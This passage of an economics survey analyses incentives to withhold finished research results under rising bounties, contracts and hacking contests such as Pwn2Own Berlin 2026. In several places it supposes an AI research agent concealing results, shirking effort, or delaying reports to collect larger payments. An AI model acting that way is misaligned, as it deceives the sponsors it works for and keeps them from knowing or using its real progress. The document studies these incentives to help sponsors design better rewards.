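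Waiting improves the work in both of these models, unlike in the bounty example, so some delay may be worthwhile. Delay can also be useful in the investment model in *Negative results in science* (Bobtcheff, Mariotti and Lévy, 2025). Players in that model invest later when their evidence is more likely to be private, and a planner who mainly wants to avoid bad projects prefers that delay.

Some evidence from science suggests that rivalry speeds up completion. In work with Ryan Hill, Stein (2021) studied a database of molecular structures and found that structures with more scientific potential attracted more competition and were finished faster, but with lower quality. The pattern was weaker among scientists whose jobs made them less concerned with publication and priority. This supports the idea that people respond to the risk of being beaten, though the study measured how long scientists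 took to complete the work, not how long they withheld finished results.

### Withholding one step of a larger problem

An agent may also hold back an intermediate result to get a head start on the next step. Banerjee, Goel and Krishnaswamy (2018), in *Re-incentivizing Discovery*, model a project divided into tasks, each with a fixed reward for the first agent to share its solution publicly. Agents can start some tasks only if they know the solutions to earlier ones. The time an agent needs for a task is random, and the average depends on the agent's ability and the task's difficulty.

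In their simplest example, two equally able agents must solve task p and then task q, which takes twice as long on average. Suppose one agent has just solved p. If it shares the answer, it collects p's reward, Rₚ, and then has an even chance of winning q's reward, R_q. If it keeps quiet, it has a one-in-three chance of solving q before the rival solves p, and then it collects both rewards. Otherwise the rival claims p and the two compete evenly for q. The payoffs are

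sharing: Rₚ + R_q/2

withholding: Rₚ/3 + 2R_q/3.

Sharing p at once is better than withholding it if 4Rₚ is greater than R_q, where Rₚ and R_q are the rewards for p and q. When q pays $10,000, the agent should share p at once if p pays $3,000, but withhold it if p pays $1,000.

Neither reward grows in this example, so an agent can have a reason to withhold a result even when rewards are fixed. A rising reward strengthens that reason. Suppose p pays a fixed $5,000, while the reward for q starts at $10,000 and grows by $1,000 a week. In week 10, q's reward reaches $20,000, four times p's. From then on, the agent would gain by concealing p even if q's reward stopped growing.

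For any number of tasks in a fixed order, Banerjee and colleagues give a sufficient condition for immediate sharing to be an equilibrium when some agents are better than others at every task by the same proportion. For every earlier task u and later task v,

Rᵤ·sᵤ ≥ α·Rᵥ·sᵥ,

where s measures how easy a task is and α is the most able agent's share of everyone's total ability. Rewards in proportion to difficulty always satisfy this, and with evenly matched agents there is plenty of room for error. If one AI agent accounts for 95 percent of the ability in the field, there is hardly any. When agents can choose between several open tasks, the sufficient condition is stricter: α is replaced by 1, so earlier tasks must pay at least as much as later ones in proportion to their difficulty.

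These conditions make sharing an equilibrium, but they do not rule out others in which agents withhold. To exclude those, Banerjee and colleagues need a group of agents that commits to sharing in advance and is collectively better at each task than any single agent outside the group. This requirement may be hard to meet when one system is far ahead.

Withholding can greatly increase the waiting time. If only the last of m equal tasks carries a reward, every agent withholds its intermediate results, and the expected time to finish is roughly proportional to m. If n equally able agents share each answer as soon as they find it, the expected time is roughly proportional to m/n. A hundred agents that keep their intermediate results secret mostly repeat each other's work.

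In other models, human scientists have more reason to share. *Why Scientists Chase Big Problems* (2016) describes work by Boyer in which the risk of losing the race for a major finding can lead researchers to publish intermediate results and take the credit for them. In a model by Heesen, sharing every partial result is the only equilibrium if the researchers are alike in certain respects. Both depend on researchers getting credit for partial results, so an AI agent that earns nothing until the whole problem is solved would not have this reason to share.

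An intermediate success can also show that a problem is easier than people feared. *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (2016) discusses a model by Choi in which this news always helps the competitor, because firms cannot hide their successes. Firms that could hide a success would have a reason to do so. But firms may also announce progress to drive out competitors who dislike risk, or to establish prior art, a public record that can prevent someone else from patenting the same thing.

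Even partners may have reasons to conceal progress. Curello (2023), in *Incentives for Collective Innovation*, models people who both use and improve a shared technology. When the technology gets slightly better, using it becomes more attractive relative to improving it, so everyone puts in less effort. A small advance can therefore leave the whole group worse off, and Curello finds that letting members discard such advances increases both effort and payoffs. The model has no rival and no rising reward, so a sponsor who finds an unreported result in a team's records cannot assume that the team was waiting for a larger payment.

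### Whether to announce that somebody has succeeded

A sponsor can also change the race by choosing what contestants learn about each other. In *Contests for Experimentation*, Halac, Kartik and Liu (2016) study contests with a fixed prize for an innovation that may be impossible. Agents become more pessimistic as they fail and eventually give up. The sponsor wants one success and decides how to share the prize and whether to announce successes as they happen.

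A contest that gives the whole prize to the first agent to succeed, and announces the success immediately, keeps the others from wasting effort afterwards. But until there is an announcement, agents also know that everyone else has failed so far, which discourages them. A hidden contest keeps results secret until a deadline and divides the prize equally among all who succeeded. An agent can then keep working in the hope that a rival has already succeeded, because that would mean the task is possible and a share of the prize is still available.

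Suppose two agents compete for $100,000, and each has a 2 percent chance of success per week of work if the task is possible. To an agent who knows the task is possible, half the prize is then worth $1,000 per week of work. The hidden contest gives the sponsor a better chance of a success if a week's work costs $500, while the public contest does if it costs $1,500. With more than two agents, the sponsor may do best to stay silent until a certain number have succeeded. These comparisons cover contests in which an earlier success never earns less than a later one.

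Halac and colleagues find that their results still hold when only the agent can see its own success, as with a withheld bounty solution, provided the agent can prove the success when it chooses to. When the first to report takes a fixed prize, an agent can never gain by delaying. Reporting at once is also optimal in the hidden contest. However, this depends on the prize not growing. If each agent's share increased with the date of its report, an agent in a hidden contest could safely wait until the deadline, because it would still receive a share if a rival reported first.

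There are also contests in which agents cannot tell on their own whether they have succeeded. Halac and colleagues give the example of Netflix, which offered $1 million for a 10 percent improvement in the accuracy of its film recommendations. Netflix tested the submitted algorithms on private data, so contestants could not be sure they had a winning algorithm without submitting it. This made it much harder to knowingly withhold one. The same arrangement would do little to stop an AI agent from withholding a mathematical proof or a faster computation, because the agent can often check those results itself.

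## Research contracts when only the researcher sees success

When a sponsor hires a single researcher for a private project, nobody else can report the result first. The rival-report rate is zero, so the researcher doesn't face the competition that might speed up a report under a public bounty. The date of the report depends on the researcher's patience and the terms of the contract.

The contract terms need to keep the researcher working and also encourage prompt reporting of success, but these goals conflict. Each period of failed work makes the researcher more doubtful that the project can succeed, so it takes a larger bonus to keep them going. Bonuses therefore seem to need to rise over time, but a rising bonus also gives a researcher who has already succeeded a reason to hide the result and wait for a larger payment.

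### A project with two chances to succeed

Suppose a project lasts two periods and is good with probability 2/3. A good project succeeds with probability 3/4 in each period of work, and a bad one never does. Each period of work costs the researcher $1,000. The sponsor cannot see whether the researcher is working, pays only for success, and cannot charge for failure. Neither party discounts the future.

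In the first period, the chance of success is 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/2, so a bonus of 2 just covers the effort. If the work fails, the researcher has to revise the odds. A good project fails with probability 1/4 and a bad one always fails, so the probability that the project is good falls to

(2/3 × 1/4) / (2/3 × 1/4 + 1/3) = 1/3.

The chance of success in the second period is then only 1/3 × 3/4 = 1/4, so it takes a bonus of 4 to cover the effort.

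With bonuses of 2 and 4, a researcher who works in both periods and reports honestly breaks even. The researcher can do better by idling in the first period and working in the second. Since no attempt has failed, the chance of success is still 1/2, but the bonus is now 4, so the expected profit is 1/2 × 4 − 1 = 1. Working in the first period and hiding any success until the second gives the same expected profit, because it also costs 1 for an even chance of earning 4. If the first attempt fails, working in the second period breaks even, so trying again doesn't change the expected profit.

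A flat bonus of 4 removes the gains from idling and from hiding a success. Honest work is now worth 1/2 × 4 − 1 = 1 in the first period and 0 in the second. Idling first is also worth 1, and reporting a success late earns the same 4 as reporting it at once. If the researcher is even slightly impatient, honest work is strictly best.

The sponsor pays for this with a rent of 1, the researcher's expected earnings beyond the cost of the effort. Two periods of work succeed with probability 5/8, so the sponsor pays 4 × 5/8 = 2.5 on average for effort that costs 1.5. The rising schedule would cost the sponsor only 1.5 if the researcher were honest. But a researcher who hides early successes also collects 4 with probability 5/8 under the rising schedule, so the sponsor pays as much as under the flat bonus and gets late results. If the researcher idles instead, the sponsor pays 2 on average and the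 project gets only one attempt.

The rising schedule therefore fails even when the sponsor can see a success immediately, because the researcher can still idle. In this example, a bonus high enough early on to prevent idling also prevents withholding.

### Stopping early instead

A sponsor can avoid paying the rent by cancelling the second period. Zhang (2015), in *Deadlines in Product Development*, studies a model with the same structure, in which the firm and the researcher both see success but only the researcher knows how much work went into it. With a binding deadline after one period, the sponsor can offer a bonus of 2 and leave the researcher no rent, because there is no later bonus to wait for.

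If a success is worth Y to the sponsor, one period yields Y/2 − 1 on average, and two periods with the flat bonus yield 5Y/8 − 2.5. The sponsor therefore prefers two periods only if Y is more than 12. The second attempt is worth its cost whenever Y is more than 4, so when Y is between 4 and 12, the sponsor abandons a project that is still worth pursuing. Practitioners seem to recognize this problem. Zhang surveyed 105 people with product development experience, who tended to agree that some products were still worth continuing when the deadline arrived.

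Zhang also finds that deadlines can become more attractive as the researcher becomes more productive. If the chance of success on a good project rises from 3/4 to 9/10, a failure is much stronger evidence that the project is bad, so the second-period bonus has to be about 6.7. The rent triples to 3, and the sponsor wants a second period only if a success is worth more than about 57. The same reasoning would apply to a very capable AI research agent whose effort the sponsor cannot observe. If the agent really tried and failed, the problem is probably hopeless, but the agent could exploit that inference by not trying.

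### Bonuses that rise slowly enough

When the researcher discounts the future, the bonus can rise a little without rewarding delay. Let δ be the value today of $1 paid one period from now. Discounting cuts the value of idling first from 1 to δ, so the first-period bonus can fall from 4 to 2 + 2δ. If δ is 0.9, the bonuses are 3.8 and 4. A researcher who succeeds early has no reason to wait for the extra 0.2, because a bonus of 4 next period is worth only 3.6 today. This follows the timing rule for a single holder with no rivals, who loses by waiting when the reward grows more slowly than the discount rate.

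The result extends to longer projects. Halac, Kartik and Liu (2016), in *Optimal Contracts for Experimentation*, study a sponsor who knows neither how hard the researcher works nor how able the researcher is, and who therefore offers a choice of contracts. When it is efficient for an abler researcher to keep trying for longer, the bonus b in the contract for the less able one follows the rule

bₜ = (1 − δ)·c/pₜ + δ·bₜ₊₁,

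where c is the cost of a period's effort and pₜ is the researcher's estimate of the chance of success in period t. The bonus rises until the contract ends, unless there is no discounting, in which case it is constant.

Moving the last term to the left shows what happens to a hidden success:

bₜ − δ·bₜ₊₁ = (1 − δ)·c/pₜ.

The right-hand side is never negative, so today's bonus is always worth at least as much as tomorrow's. Halac and colleagues first assume that the sponsor sees success, then ask what changes if only the researcher sees it and can prove it at any time. They find that the sponsor loses nothing, because a researcher on any of their proposed contracts would report success at once. But some other contracts that are just as good when success is public would not work when it is private.

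In the main analysis by Halac and colleagues, the researcher can also pay a fee to join the project. In the two-period example, a fee of 1 would let the sponsor recover the whole rent. A firm that runs AI agents might agree to such a fee, but a researcher without savings could not pay it. Halac and colleagues also examine a case without fees or discounting. They find that a constant bonus still works for the less able researcher, although both types of researcher then keep a rent.

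### Clues that only the researcher sees

So far, the researcher learns about the project only from success and failure. Real research also produces clues, such as a promising test result that only an expert can interpret. Li (2026), in *Contracting for Experimentation with Private Findings*, shows that such clues can make a rising bonus the sponsor's best choice, provided the sponsor can see the final success.

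In Li's model, a project is either promising or unpromising. Either kind can succeed, but a promising one is more likely to. While working, the researcher may also come across a "finding", which occurs only in promising projects and so proves that the project is promising. The finding itself has no value to the sponsor. The sponsor commits to a contract at the start, cannot see the researcher's effort, and cannot make the researcher pay anything back.

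In Li's example, each period of work costs the researcher 1. The project is promising with probability 3/4 at the start. Each period of work succeeds with probability 1/2 if the project is promising and 1/10 if it is not. A promising project also yields a finding with probability 1/10 per period. A researcher who knows that the project is promising will work for a bonus of 2, since a 1/2 chance of receiving 2 covers the cost of the work. A researcher who has worked for two periods without a success or a finding needs a bonus of about 3.68 to work for a third.

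If the sponsor could see findings, the best contract would offer a bonus of 3.68 for the first three periods and cut it to 2 as soon as a finding appeared. This contract fails when only the researcher sees findings, because a researcher with a finding would conceal it and keep working for 3.68. Li proves that paying researchers to report findings gains the sponsor nothing over announcing a list of bonuses in advance. In the example, the best list is 3.57, 3.61, 3.68, and then 2 in every later period. A researcher without a finding gives up after the third period, while one with a finding continues until the project succeeds.

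The bonus rises because an early finding is worth more to the researcher than a late one. A researcher who gets a finding in period 1 can work through periods 2 and 3 knowing the odds are good, and expects to earn about 1.23 beyond the cost of effort. A finding in period 2 is worth about 0.84, and one in period 3 is worth nothing, because the bonus is about to drop to 2. The prospect of a finding therefore gives the researcher an extra reason to work at the beginning, so the sponsor can offer a smaller bonus then. As that prospect loses value, the bonus has to make up the difference. The bonus rises even without discounting, and the researcher's growing pessimism is not the cause.

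Li also considers findings that the researcher can prove, for example with a laboratory record or a formal mathematical proof. The same list of bonuses remains optimal, and the sponsor is no better off. Proof prevents a researcher from inventing a finding, but not from concealing one. A sponsor who requires AI agents to submit machine-checked proofs would face the same limit.

The sponsor's promise also matters because, if the sponsor could reset the bonus every period, it would cut the bonus to 2 as soon as the researcher reported a finding. A researcher who expected higher bonuses would then keep the finding secret. Li compares the announced list with grants from the US National Institutes of Health, which uses progress reports to decide whether a project continues but generally sets each year's amount in advance.

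### When the success is private too

Li's rising list of rewards stops working if only the researcher sees the success and nobody discounts the future. A researcher who succeeded in period 1 would wait two periods to collect 3.68 instead of 3.57. The gain is only about 3 percent, but without discounting, the delay doesn't reduce the reward's value.

This problem did not arise in the contracts of Halac and colleagues because their bonuses rise no faster than discounting allows. In Li's model, the fading hope of a finding adds to the rise, and the equation for a hidden success becomes

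bₜ − δ·bₜ₊₁ = (1 − δ)·c/pₜ − hₜ,

where hₜ is the value of getting a finding one period earlier, multiplied by the number of findings the researcher expects per success. If there is no discounting, the first term on the right is zero and hₜ makes the whole side negative, so the researcher waits. With enough discounting, the researcher reports at once. In the example with three research periods, Li's formulas put the dividing line at a discount of about 2.5 percent per period. Few researchers are that impatient if a period is a week, but many may be if it is a year.

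Without discounting, Li's Proposition 8 replaces the rising list with one of two schedules that never rise. The number of research periods, in which a researcher without a finding should work, is fixed in advance. The flattened schedule pays the rising list's last and highest research bonus in all of those periods, then drops to the low bonus. The constant schedule pays the same bonus in every period until the project ends, set just high enough to persuade a researcher without a finding to work in the last research period.

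Li's formulas give the following figures for the example. The rent is what the researcher expects to earn beyond the cost of effort when reporting each success immediately.

| Schedule | Bonus in periods 1, 2 and 3 | Bonus afterwards | Expected rent | Does hiding a success pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | 3.57, 3.61, 3.68 | 2 | 0.62 | Yes |
| Constant | 3.56 throughout | 3.56 | 0.63 | No |
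| Flattened | 3.68 throughout | 2 | 0.68 | No |

The constant schedule is the better choice here. It costs the sponsor only about 0.01 more than the rising schedule would with an honest researcher. If a researcher hid every early success under the rising schedule, they would collect 3.68 for each, and the sponsor would pay as much as under the constant schedule.

The choice between the two schedules depends on the cheapest way to persuade a doubtful researcher to work in the last research period. The sponsor can raise the bonus for success during the research periods, but because bonuses cannot rise over time, it must then also pay the higher amount for earlier successes. Or it can raise the bonus that applies after those periods, which makes a finding more valuable, but it then pays more to everyone who had a finding earlier and is still working.

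If findings are rare compared with successes, few researchers will have had an early finding, so raising the later bonus is cheaper. The sponsor therefore raises it and lowers the research bonus until the two are equal. Li proves that the constant schedule is best at any starting odds if a finding in a promising project is no more likely per period than a success in an unpromising one. The example meets this condition because both probabilities are 1/10.

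If findings arrive faster than that, the flattened schedule is best when the project is unlikely to be promising, and the constant schedule is best when it is likely to be. Suppose there are two research periods, and a promising project yields a finding with probability 1/2 per period and an unpromising one with probability 1/20. If the project has a 5 percent initial chance of being promising, the flattened schedule leaves a rent of 0.39 and the constant schedule leaves 0.41. At 30 percent, the constant schedule leaves the lower rent, 1.11 compared with 1.25.

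Proposition 8 does not determine how many research periods the sponsor should choose or which schedule is best with moderate discounting. It also assumes that the researcher makes no further progress while hiding a success, so it leaves out the temptation to use a secret result as a head start on the next problem.

### Bonuses that fall over time

The case for rising bonuses largely disappears when everyone knows the project is possible. Mason and Välimäki (2011), in *Dynamic Moral Hazard and Stopping*, study projects of this kind, such as selling a house or finding a candidate for a job. The agent's hidden effort determines the chance of finishing at any moment, and each extra unit of effort is harder for the agent than the one before. The sponsor sees when the project is finished, can commit to a schedule of pay, and cannot charge the agent. The agent is no more patient than the sponsor.

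Under these assumptions, the sponsor does best by promising less for later success. An agent who fails today can try again tomorrow, so generous pay tomorrow weakens the reason to work hard today. The agent's effort and expected future income also fall over time. If the agent is as patient as the sponsor, pay and effort fall towards zero, and for some kinds of effort cost the agent may never finish. If the agent is less patient, pay and effort level off above zero.

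A falling bonus would also give the holder of a finished result a reason to report it promptly, although Mason and Välimäki do not need this effect because their sponsor sees success directly. The sponsor would find it hard to keep a promise of falling pay. Once pay has fallen far enough, the sponsor would like to revive the agent's effort with a temporary bonus, and an agent who expects that bonus has a reason to hold back effort. If the sponsor cannot commit in advance, its best option is to let pay fall for a while and then keep it constant.

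Falling pay also works poorly in the two-period example, where the researcher becomes discouraged after a failure. The second-period bonus must be at least 4, so a falling schedule would have to start above 4 and leave the researcher an even larger rent.

### Making silence less comfortable

A sponsor can also leave the bonus alone and change what happens to someone who reports nothing. Curello and Sinander (2021), in *Screening for Breakthroughs*, study an agent who learns at a random time that a better way of doing things has become available. The breakthrough requires no effort from the agent. The agent can prove it has occurred but would rather not, because the sponsor's preferred use of it would leave the agent worse off. For example, a manager may notice that a team member is ready for a bigger job elsewhere in the company but say nothing to keep that person. The sponsor can commit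 in advance to how well the agent will fare with and without disclosure.

The best schemes make silence less attractive over time. In a simple case, where the sponsor's payoff changes at a constant rate with the agent's, an agent who has disclosed nothing is well off until a deadline and worse off afterwards. In other cases the decline may be gradual. An agent who discloses gets exactly what continued silence would have been worth, so the agent cannot gain by waiting.

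Suppose an agent who stays silent receives $10,000 a month until a deadline one year away and $4,000 a month after that, and the discount rate is 1 percent a month. An agent who discloses at the beginning must get the equivalent of about $4,680 a month permanently. The figure is about $4,350 halfway to the deadline and $4,000 from the deadline onwards. Unlike a rising bounty, the reward for disclosure falls as the deadline approaches.

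The deadline also hurts agents who have nothing to disclose. Curello and Sinander apply their results to unemployment insurance, where the state cannot see job offers, and suggest that the results may help explain why Germany and France pay generous benefits up to a deadline and low ones afterwards. A worker who has received no offers loses the generous benefit just like one who has turned offers down. A research sponsor who cut the funding of every project that had reported no result would also punish researchers who had nothing to report, and might stop work that could have produced a result.

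With an AI research agent, the sponsor would also have to know what the agent values while it is silent. Cutting its computing budget after a deadline may pressure an agent that is trying to complete other tasks, but it would do little to one that already has its result and cares only about the final payment.

### Rewards that rise because ideas are scarce

Sometimes the sponsor doesn't know who might solve the problem and cannot hire anyone in particular. In *Scarcity of Ideas and R&D Options*, Erkal and Scotchmer (2009) assume that ideas for meeting a particular need occur to random people at random times. Each person has at most one idea, and only that person knows what it would cost to develop. The sponsor wants an idea that is cheap to develop but doesn't want to wait forever for one.

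If the sponsor knows how often ideas occur, the best reward is constant. If the sponsor doesn't know this, a long period without a solution suggests that ideas are rare, so the sponsor should become willing to pay for more expensive ones, and the best reward rises with delay. This rise is better justified than one meant to find a seller's lowest price, because the sponsor has learned something about the problem.

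Erkal and Scotchmer do let innovators bank their ideas, which means remembering them and developing them later. A banked idea is not a finished result, because its owner still has to pay for the development. In the terms used for bounties, this is postponed search and not withholding. The owner of an idea with development cost c waits while

B′(t) > k·(B(t) − c),

where B(t) is the reward and k is again the discount rate plus the risk that somebody else gets there first. To persuade the owner of the most expensive acceptable idea to start at once, the sponsor has to offer B′(t)/k more than the idea costs. This is the same markup that an agent could extract from the weekly bounty by postponing its search.

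As with the weekly bounty, someone holding a finished result has less reason to wait than someone who still has costs to pay. So if a reward rises slowly enough that people develop every acceptable idea immediately, they will also report finished results immediately. A sponsor can have both a rising reward and prompt reports only by starting with a reward well above the cost of the ideas it is meant to attract.

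The sponsor also has to know what innovators believe about their competition, because those beliefs determine k. This is a demanding requirement for a sponsor who started out not knowing how common ideas were. The assumption of one idea per person fits AI systems poorly, since a single system may generate many ideas for the same problem.

Some of the delay in this model is desirable. It makes sense to wait a while before developing an expensive idea, in case somebody thinks of a cheaper one. Erkal and Scotchmer find that society does better when people can save ideas for later than when they forget them.

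### What contract theory cannot settle

The best bonus in these models rises, stays flat or falls, depending on the assumptions. To choose among them, a sponsor has to know whether the researcher doubts the project, sees private clues, or discounts the future, and often can't find out. Small mistakes can matter. In the two-period example, a flat bonus of 4 keeps the researcher working if the project is good with probability 2/3. If the researcher privately puts that probability at 1/2, the bonus is still enough for the first period, but after a failure it would take about 6.7 to make a second attempt worthwhile. A sponsor who then raises the bonus to save the project is offering a rising reward, which gives researchers who see it a reason to hide their next success.

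The theory also cannot predict how often people withhold results. It assumes that researchers care only about expected income and would withhold a result for any gain, however small. In Li's example, withholding raises the bonus by about 3 percent. Many researchers would forgo that gain to get the credit sooner, to avoid being caught, or because they think hiding results is wrong. An AI agent trained to maximise its payment might not forgo it, but experiments would be needed to find out.

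Sponsors need to offer large bonuses because research takes effort that the researcher would rather avoid and the sponsor can't observe. An AI agent that works whenever it is told to needs no bonus to overcome discouragement, so its sponsor would have no reason to let the bonus rise. But the firm running the agent pays for the computing time, and it can decide when to start the agent and when to report its findings. If the firm works for an outside sponsor, the contract problem remains, with the firm in the researcher's place.

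## Vulnerabilities saved up for hacking contests and higher bounties

Software flaws are a good test of whether people wait for a better price, because the same flaw can be worth much more on some dates than on others. A hacking contest raises the reward in one large step, on a date everyone knows in advance. A flaw may earn little or nothing for most of the year and a big prize on the day of the contest.

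Suppose a contest pays $100,000 for a flaw that the software company would buy for $20,000 on any day. If k is again the holder's discount rate plus the rival-report rate, waiting pays when the contest is less than

ln(100,000/20,000)/k

away. With a k of 2.1 percent a week, that is about 77 weeks, so a researcher would save a flaw for a yearly contest even after finding it the day after the last one. With a k of 10.1 percent, the limit is about 16 weeks. Researchers would then report most flaws at once, and the company would hear little in the four months before the contest. The company may also find and repair the flaw itself, and that chance belongs in k as well.

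### Google gives up its yearly contest

Google used to run Pwnium, a contest for attacks on its Chrome software. The 2014 prize pool was about $2.7 million. Researchers had one day a year to present their work, during the CanSecWest security conference in March. They had to register beforehand, attend in person, and have a finished chain of flaws (several flaws that together take over a system).

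In February 2015 Google replaced its Pwnium contest with rewards of up to $50,000 that researchers could claim all year. Willis (2015) gave "bug hoarding" as one reason in *Pwnium V*. A researcher who found a good enough chain of bugs would very probably keep it until the contest. This left users exposed, and the researcher might lose the reward to someone else who had found the same flaw.

This judgement deserves some weight because it comes from a sponsor who knew the contestants, but Willis gives no count of delayed reports and no discovery dates. The new policy announced in the post also had other attractions, such as making it easier to take part. When Google asked its "handful of participants" whether they wanted to report all year, they said they did, which is weak evidence that they sometimes had something to report in other months.

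By the timing rule, the change should work, because a constant reward gives researchers no reason to wait. Google also reserved the right to cancel the programme at any time, which is another reason to report early. But Google could remove only its own contest, so researchers could still save browser flaws for Pwn2Own, a longer-running contest with a different organiser.

### Pwn2Own Berlin, May 2026

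The Zero Day Initiative, which belongs to the security company Trend Micro, buys flaws year-round and also runs Pwn2Own, a contest in which entrants attack fully updated products live. The organisers pass the flaws to the vendors, who get 90 days to repair them. In March 2026, *Announcing Pwn2Own Berlin for 2026* (2026) offered more than $1 million in cash and prizes for attacks on 31 targets. Registration was to close on 7 May and the contest was to begin on 14 May, so anyone who found a suitable flaw that March could know about the prize two months ahead.

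Pwn2Own's organisers prepared for a busy year but still underestimated how busy it would be. In Security Point Break's *Pwn2Own Finds an AI Problem of Its Own* (2026), Dustin Childs of the Zero Day Initiative said that close to 100 entries arrived in the last 72 hours of registration. He attributed the increase to researchers who used AI tools both to find flaws and to write the documents needed to register.

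Trend Micro confirms that the contest reached capacity for the first time and that the organisers closed submissions before the planned deadline. Hackread's *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026 Hits Capacity as Rejected Hackers Release 0-Days* (2026) dates the closure to 7 May, the day of the deadline, so the organisers may have closed submissions only a few hours early.

The contest organizers turned away researchers who already had working attacks. One, who uses the name ggwhyp, could take over a Windows computer through the Firefox browser by using a chain of flaws. After the rejection, ggwhyp reported the chain to Mozilla, which makes Firefox. Mozilla confirmed to Security Point Break that it had repaired the flaws in a version released in the week of the contest. Childs confirmed that the repair "ended up knocking out other Firefox entries from the competition". Those contestants were still keeping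 their work secret when the repair came out, a few days before they could have been paid for it.

One website also gave larger numbers, reporting that the organisers rejected more than 150 researchers and that a single group, xchglabs, had 86 flaws ready. Security Point Break repeated both figures but had not verified them. Hackread described a wave of "revenge disclosure", with researchers giving their secrets away online. That seems exaggerated, at least for Firefox, because Mozilla knew of demonstration videos but no published attack code.

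The contest went ahead with the remaining entries. On the last day, *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (Childs, 2026) reported final totals of 47 previously unknown flaws and $1,298,250 in prizes.

### How many flaws were waiting, and for how long

Just before the contest, then, researchers knew of at least 47 unreported flaws in widely used products, including only those the organisers counted as new. If the unverified counts are right, the total was much larger. Childs also said that submissions had risen 450 percent over the previous year, but that figure covers the Zero Day Initiative's whole programme, and many of the submissions were poor. The organisers use AI to filter them, so an analyst looks at 20 cases instead of 1,000.

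Some of this waiting comes from the contest's rules. A flaw that the organisers already know about does not earn the full award, so a contestant who registers a finished attack has to keep it quiet for at least a week. Vendors and their users bear the risk during that week.

ggwhyp's case comes closest to an experiment. The rejection removed the prize, and with it the reason to wait, and the report to Mozilla followed. This suggests that the contest had been delaying the report, but not whether it had done so for three days or six months.

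The rush of late entries does not resolve that question either. Someone who registered in the last 72 hours might have saved a flaw since the autumn or found one that week. AI tools make the second possibility quite believable. TechSpot's *AI is flooding Apple with fake bug reports* (2026) describes how the seven-person security firm Bynario used ChatGPT to find more than 50 flaws in Apple's software in three weeks. According to Trend Micro, most Pwn2Own contestants used AI agents to search for flaws and develop attacks, and only a few teams used none.

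Many of the targets were also new. The 2025 contest had a single AI category, which the organisers split into four for 2026, including one for AI coding agents. A researcher who found a flaw in a coding agent in January could not be sure the contest would pay for it, so they had less reason to save it.

Teams also have a reason to postpone their search, since a flaw found in March may be repaired by May. A team that trusts its tools to find a flaw in a few days can begin just before the deadline. In this contest people presumably made that choice, using AI agents as tools, so the episode is not evidence that an agent would choose to wait on its own.

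### The risk of waiting for a contest

Repairs had ruined contest entries before the Firefox case. *Behind the Scenes of Pwn2Own Toronto 2022* (Gorenc, 2022) describes a contest that had 85 entries until several manufacturers updated their products. The router maker Netgear released a fix for flaws that contestants were about to demonstrate. Many contestants withdrew, and at one point just over 50 entries were left. Some researchers quickly found a way around the repairs and entered again, which raised the total to 66.

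Those numbers roughly suggest that a saved flaw has about a 60 percent chance of surviving until the contest. At those odds, waiting earns more on average if the prize is more than 1.7 times what the holder could get today. The risk is smaller for researchers who can rebuild a broken attack in days. So the losses in Toronto were large, but they would not deter someone who expected the contest to pay several times as much as the vendor.

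Rivals can also cause such losses deliberately. According to Gorenc, contestants have reported flaws to the organisers and vendors before an event to "kill their competitor's bugs", and it sometimes works. These rivals may report a flaw to stop somebody else from collecting the reward, whereas rivals in the bounty models report to collect it themselves. The Zero Day Initiative's rules may add to the temptation, because a contestant can register only once for each target. A team with two separate attacks on the same product can use one on stage and report the flaw behind the other to sabotage a competitor.

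A contestant can lose the whole prize if a flaw is repaired before the contest, but may lose only part of it if someone else has already found the same flaw. On the last day in Berlin, three of the eight successful attacks relied at least partly on a flaw that was not new, and those contestants still received between $7,000 and $20,000. Researchers have measured in several ways how often two people find the same flaw, which matters well beyond contests.

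The researchers rejected in Berlin all lost their reason for secrecy at about the same time, a week before the contest. The rate of rival reports therefore jumped just before the accepted contestants could compete, which raised the risk that someone else would report their vulnerabilities first.

### Telling hoarding from new effort

When more reports arrive after a reward goes up, researchers may have been saving flaws, or they may have looked harder because of the higher reward. The timing of the reports can help distinguish the two. Suppose a company receives ten reports of serious flaws a month and doubles its reward in April. The following invented figures illustrate what to look for.

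| What happens | Jan | Feb | Mar | Apr | May | Jun | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers expect the increase and save flaws for it | 4 | 4 | 4 | 28 | 10 | 10 | 60 |
| A surprise increase brings out flaws they already knew | 10 | 10 | 10 | 25 | 10 | 10 | 75 |
| The increase leads to new searching | 10 | 10 | 10 | 12 | 15 | 18 | 75 |

If researchers save flaws for an increase they expect, reports dip before April and spike by the same amount afterwards. The company gets the same 60 reports, but 18 arrive late and cost twice as much. An unexpected increase cannot cause a dip beforehand, but it can still bring in flaws that researchers had already found, such as those that were not worth writing up at the old price or that they were keeping for another buyer. If the higher bounty prompts new searching, reports should rise gradually and stay high, because searching takes time.

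Other evidence helps when the monthly counts are unclear. Searching takes working hours, so researchers who turn to flaws with high bounties should report fewer with low bounties, while submitting finished work takes hardly any time. The age of the faulty code also limits how long anyone can have held the flaw. When an AI agent found the flaw, the sponsor may be able to look up the discovery date in the agent's logs, if the operator keeps and shares them.

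### Google's reward increase of July 2024

*Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) studies a large change in the bounties paid by Google's main reward programme. The programme had barely changed its payments since 2013, but in July 2024 Google raised the maximum for flaws in Tier 0, the systems where an attack would have global impact, from $31,337 to $101,010. It left the rewards for the lowest tier about the same.

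The data cover 957 flaws that 487 researchers reported in 2023 and 2024. Wang and colleagues compared average monthly reports before and after the July 2024 change. They also fitted a trend line to each period to see whether reports jumped that month and whether they grew faster afterwards. For comparison, they used two other Google programmes whose reward policies had not changed.

Reports rose by 37 percent, from about 35 to 48 a month, while the average payment rose by 177 percent. The table gives the elasticity, which is the percentage change in reports divided by the percentage change in the average payment. A p-value is the probability of getting an estimate at least that far from zero if nothing had really changed.

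| Type of flaw | Elasticity (95% interval) | Jump in monthly reports | Change in monthly trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.21 (0.09 to 0.45) | +10.1 (p = 0.27) | −11.0 (p = 0.25) |
| High or critical severity | 0.24 (0.08 to 0.58) | +6.3 (p = 0.42) | −2.0 (p = 0.67) |
| Exceptionally good reports | 1.34 (0.36 to 5.39) | +4.0 (p = 0.07) | +1.1 (p = 0.55) |
| Tier 0 | 7.24 (2.20 to 32.44) | +2.3 (p = 0.03) | +1.0 (p = 0.38) |

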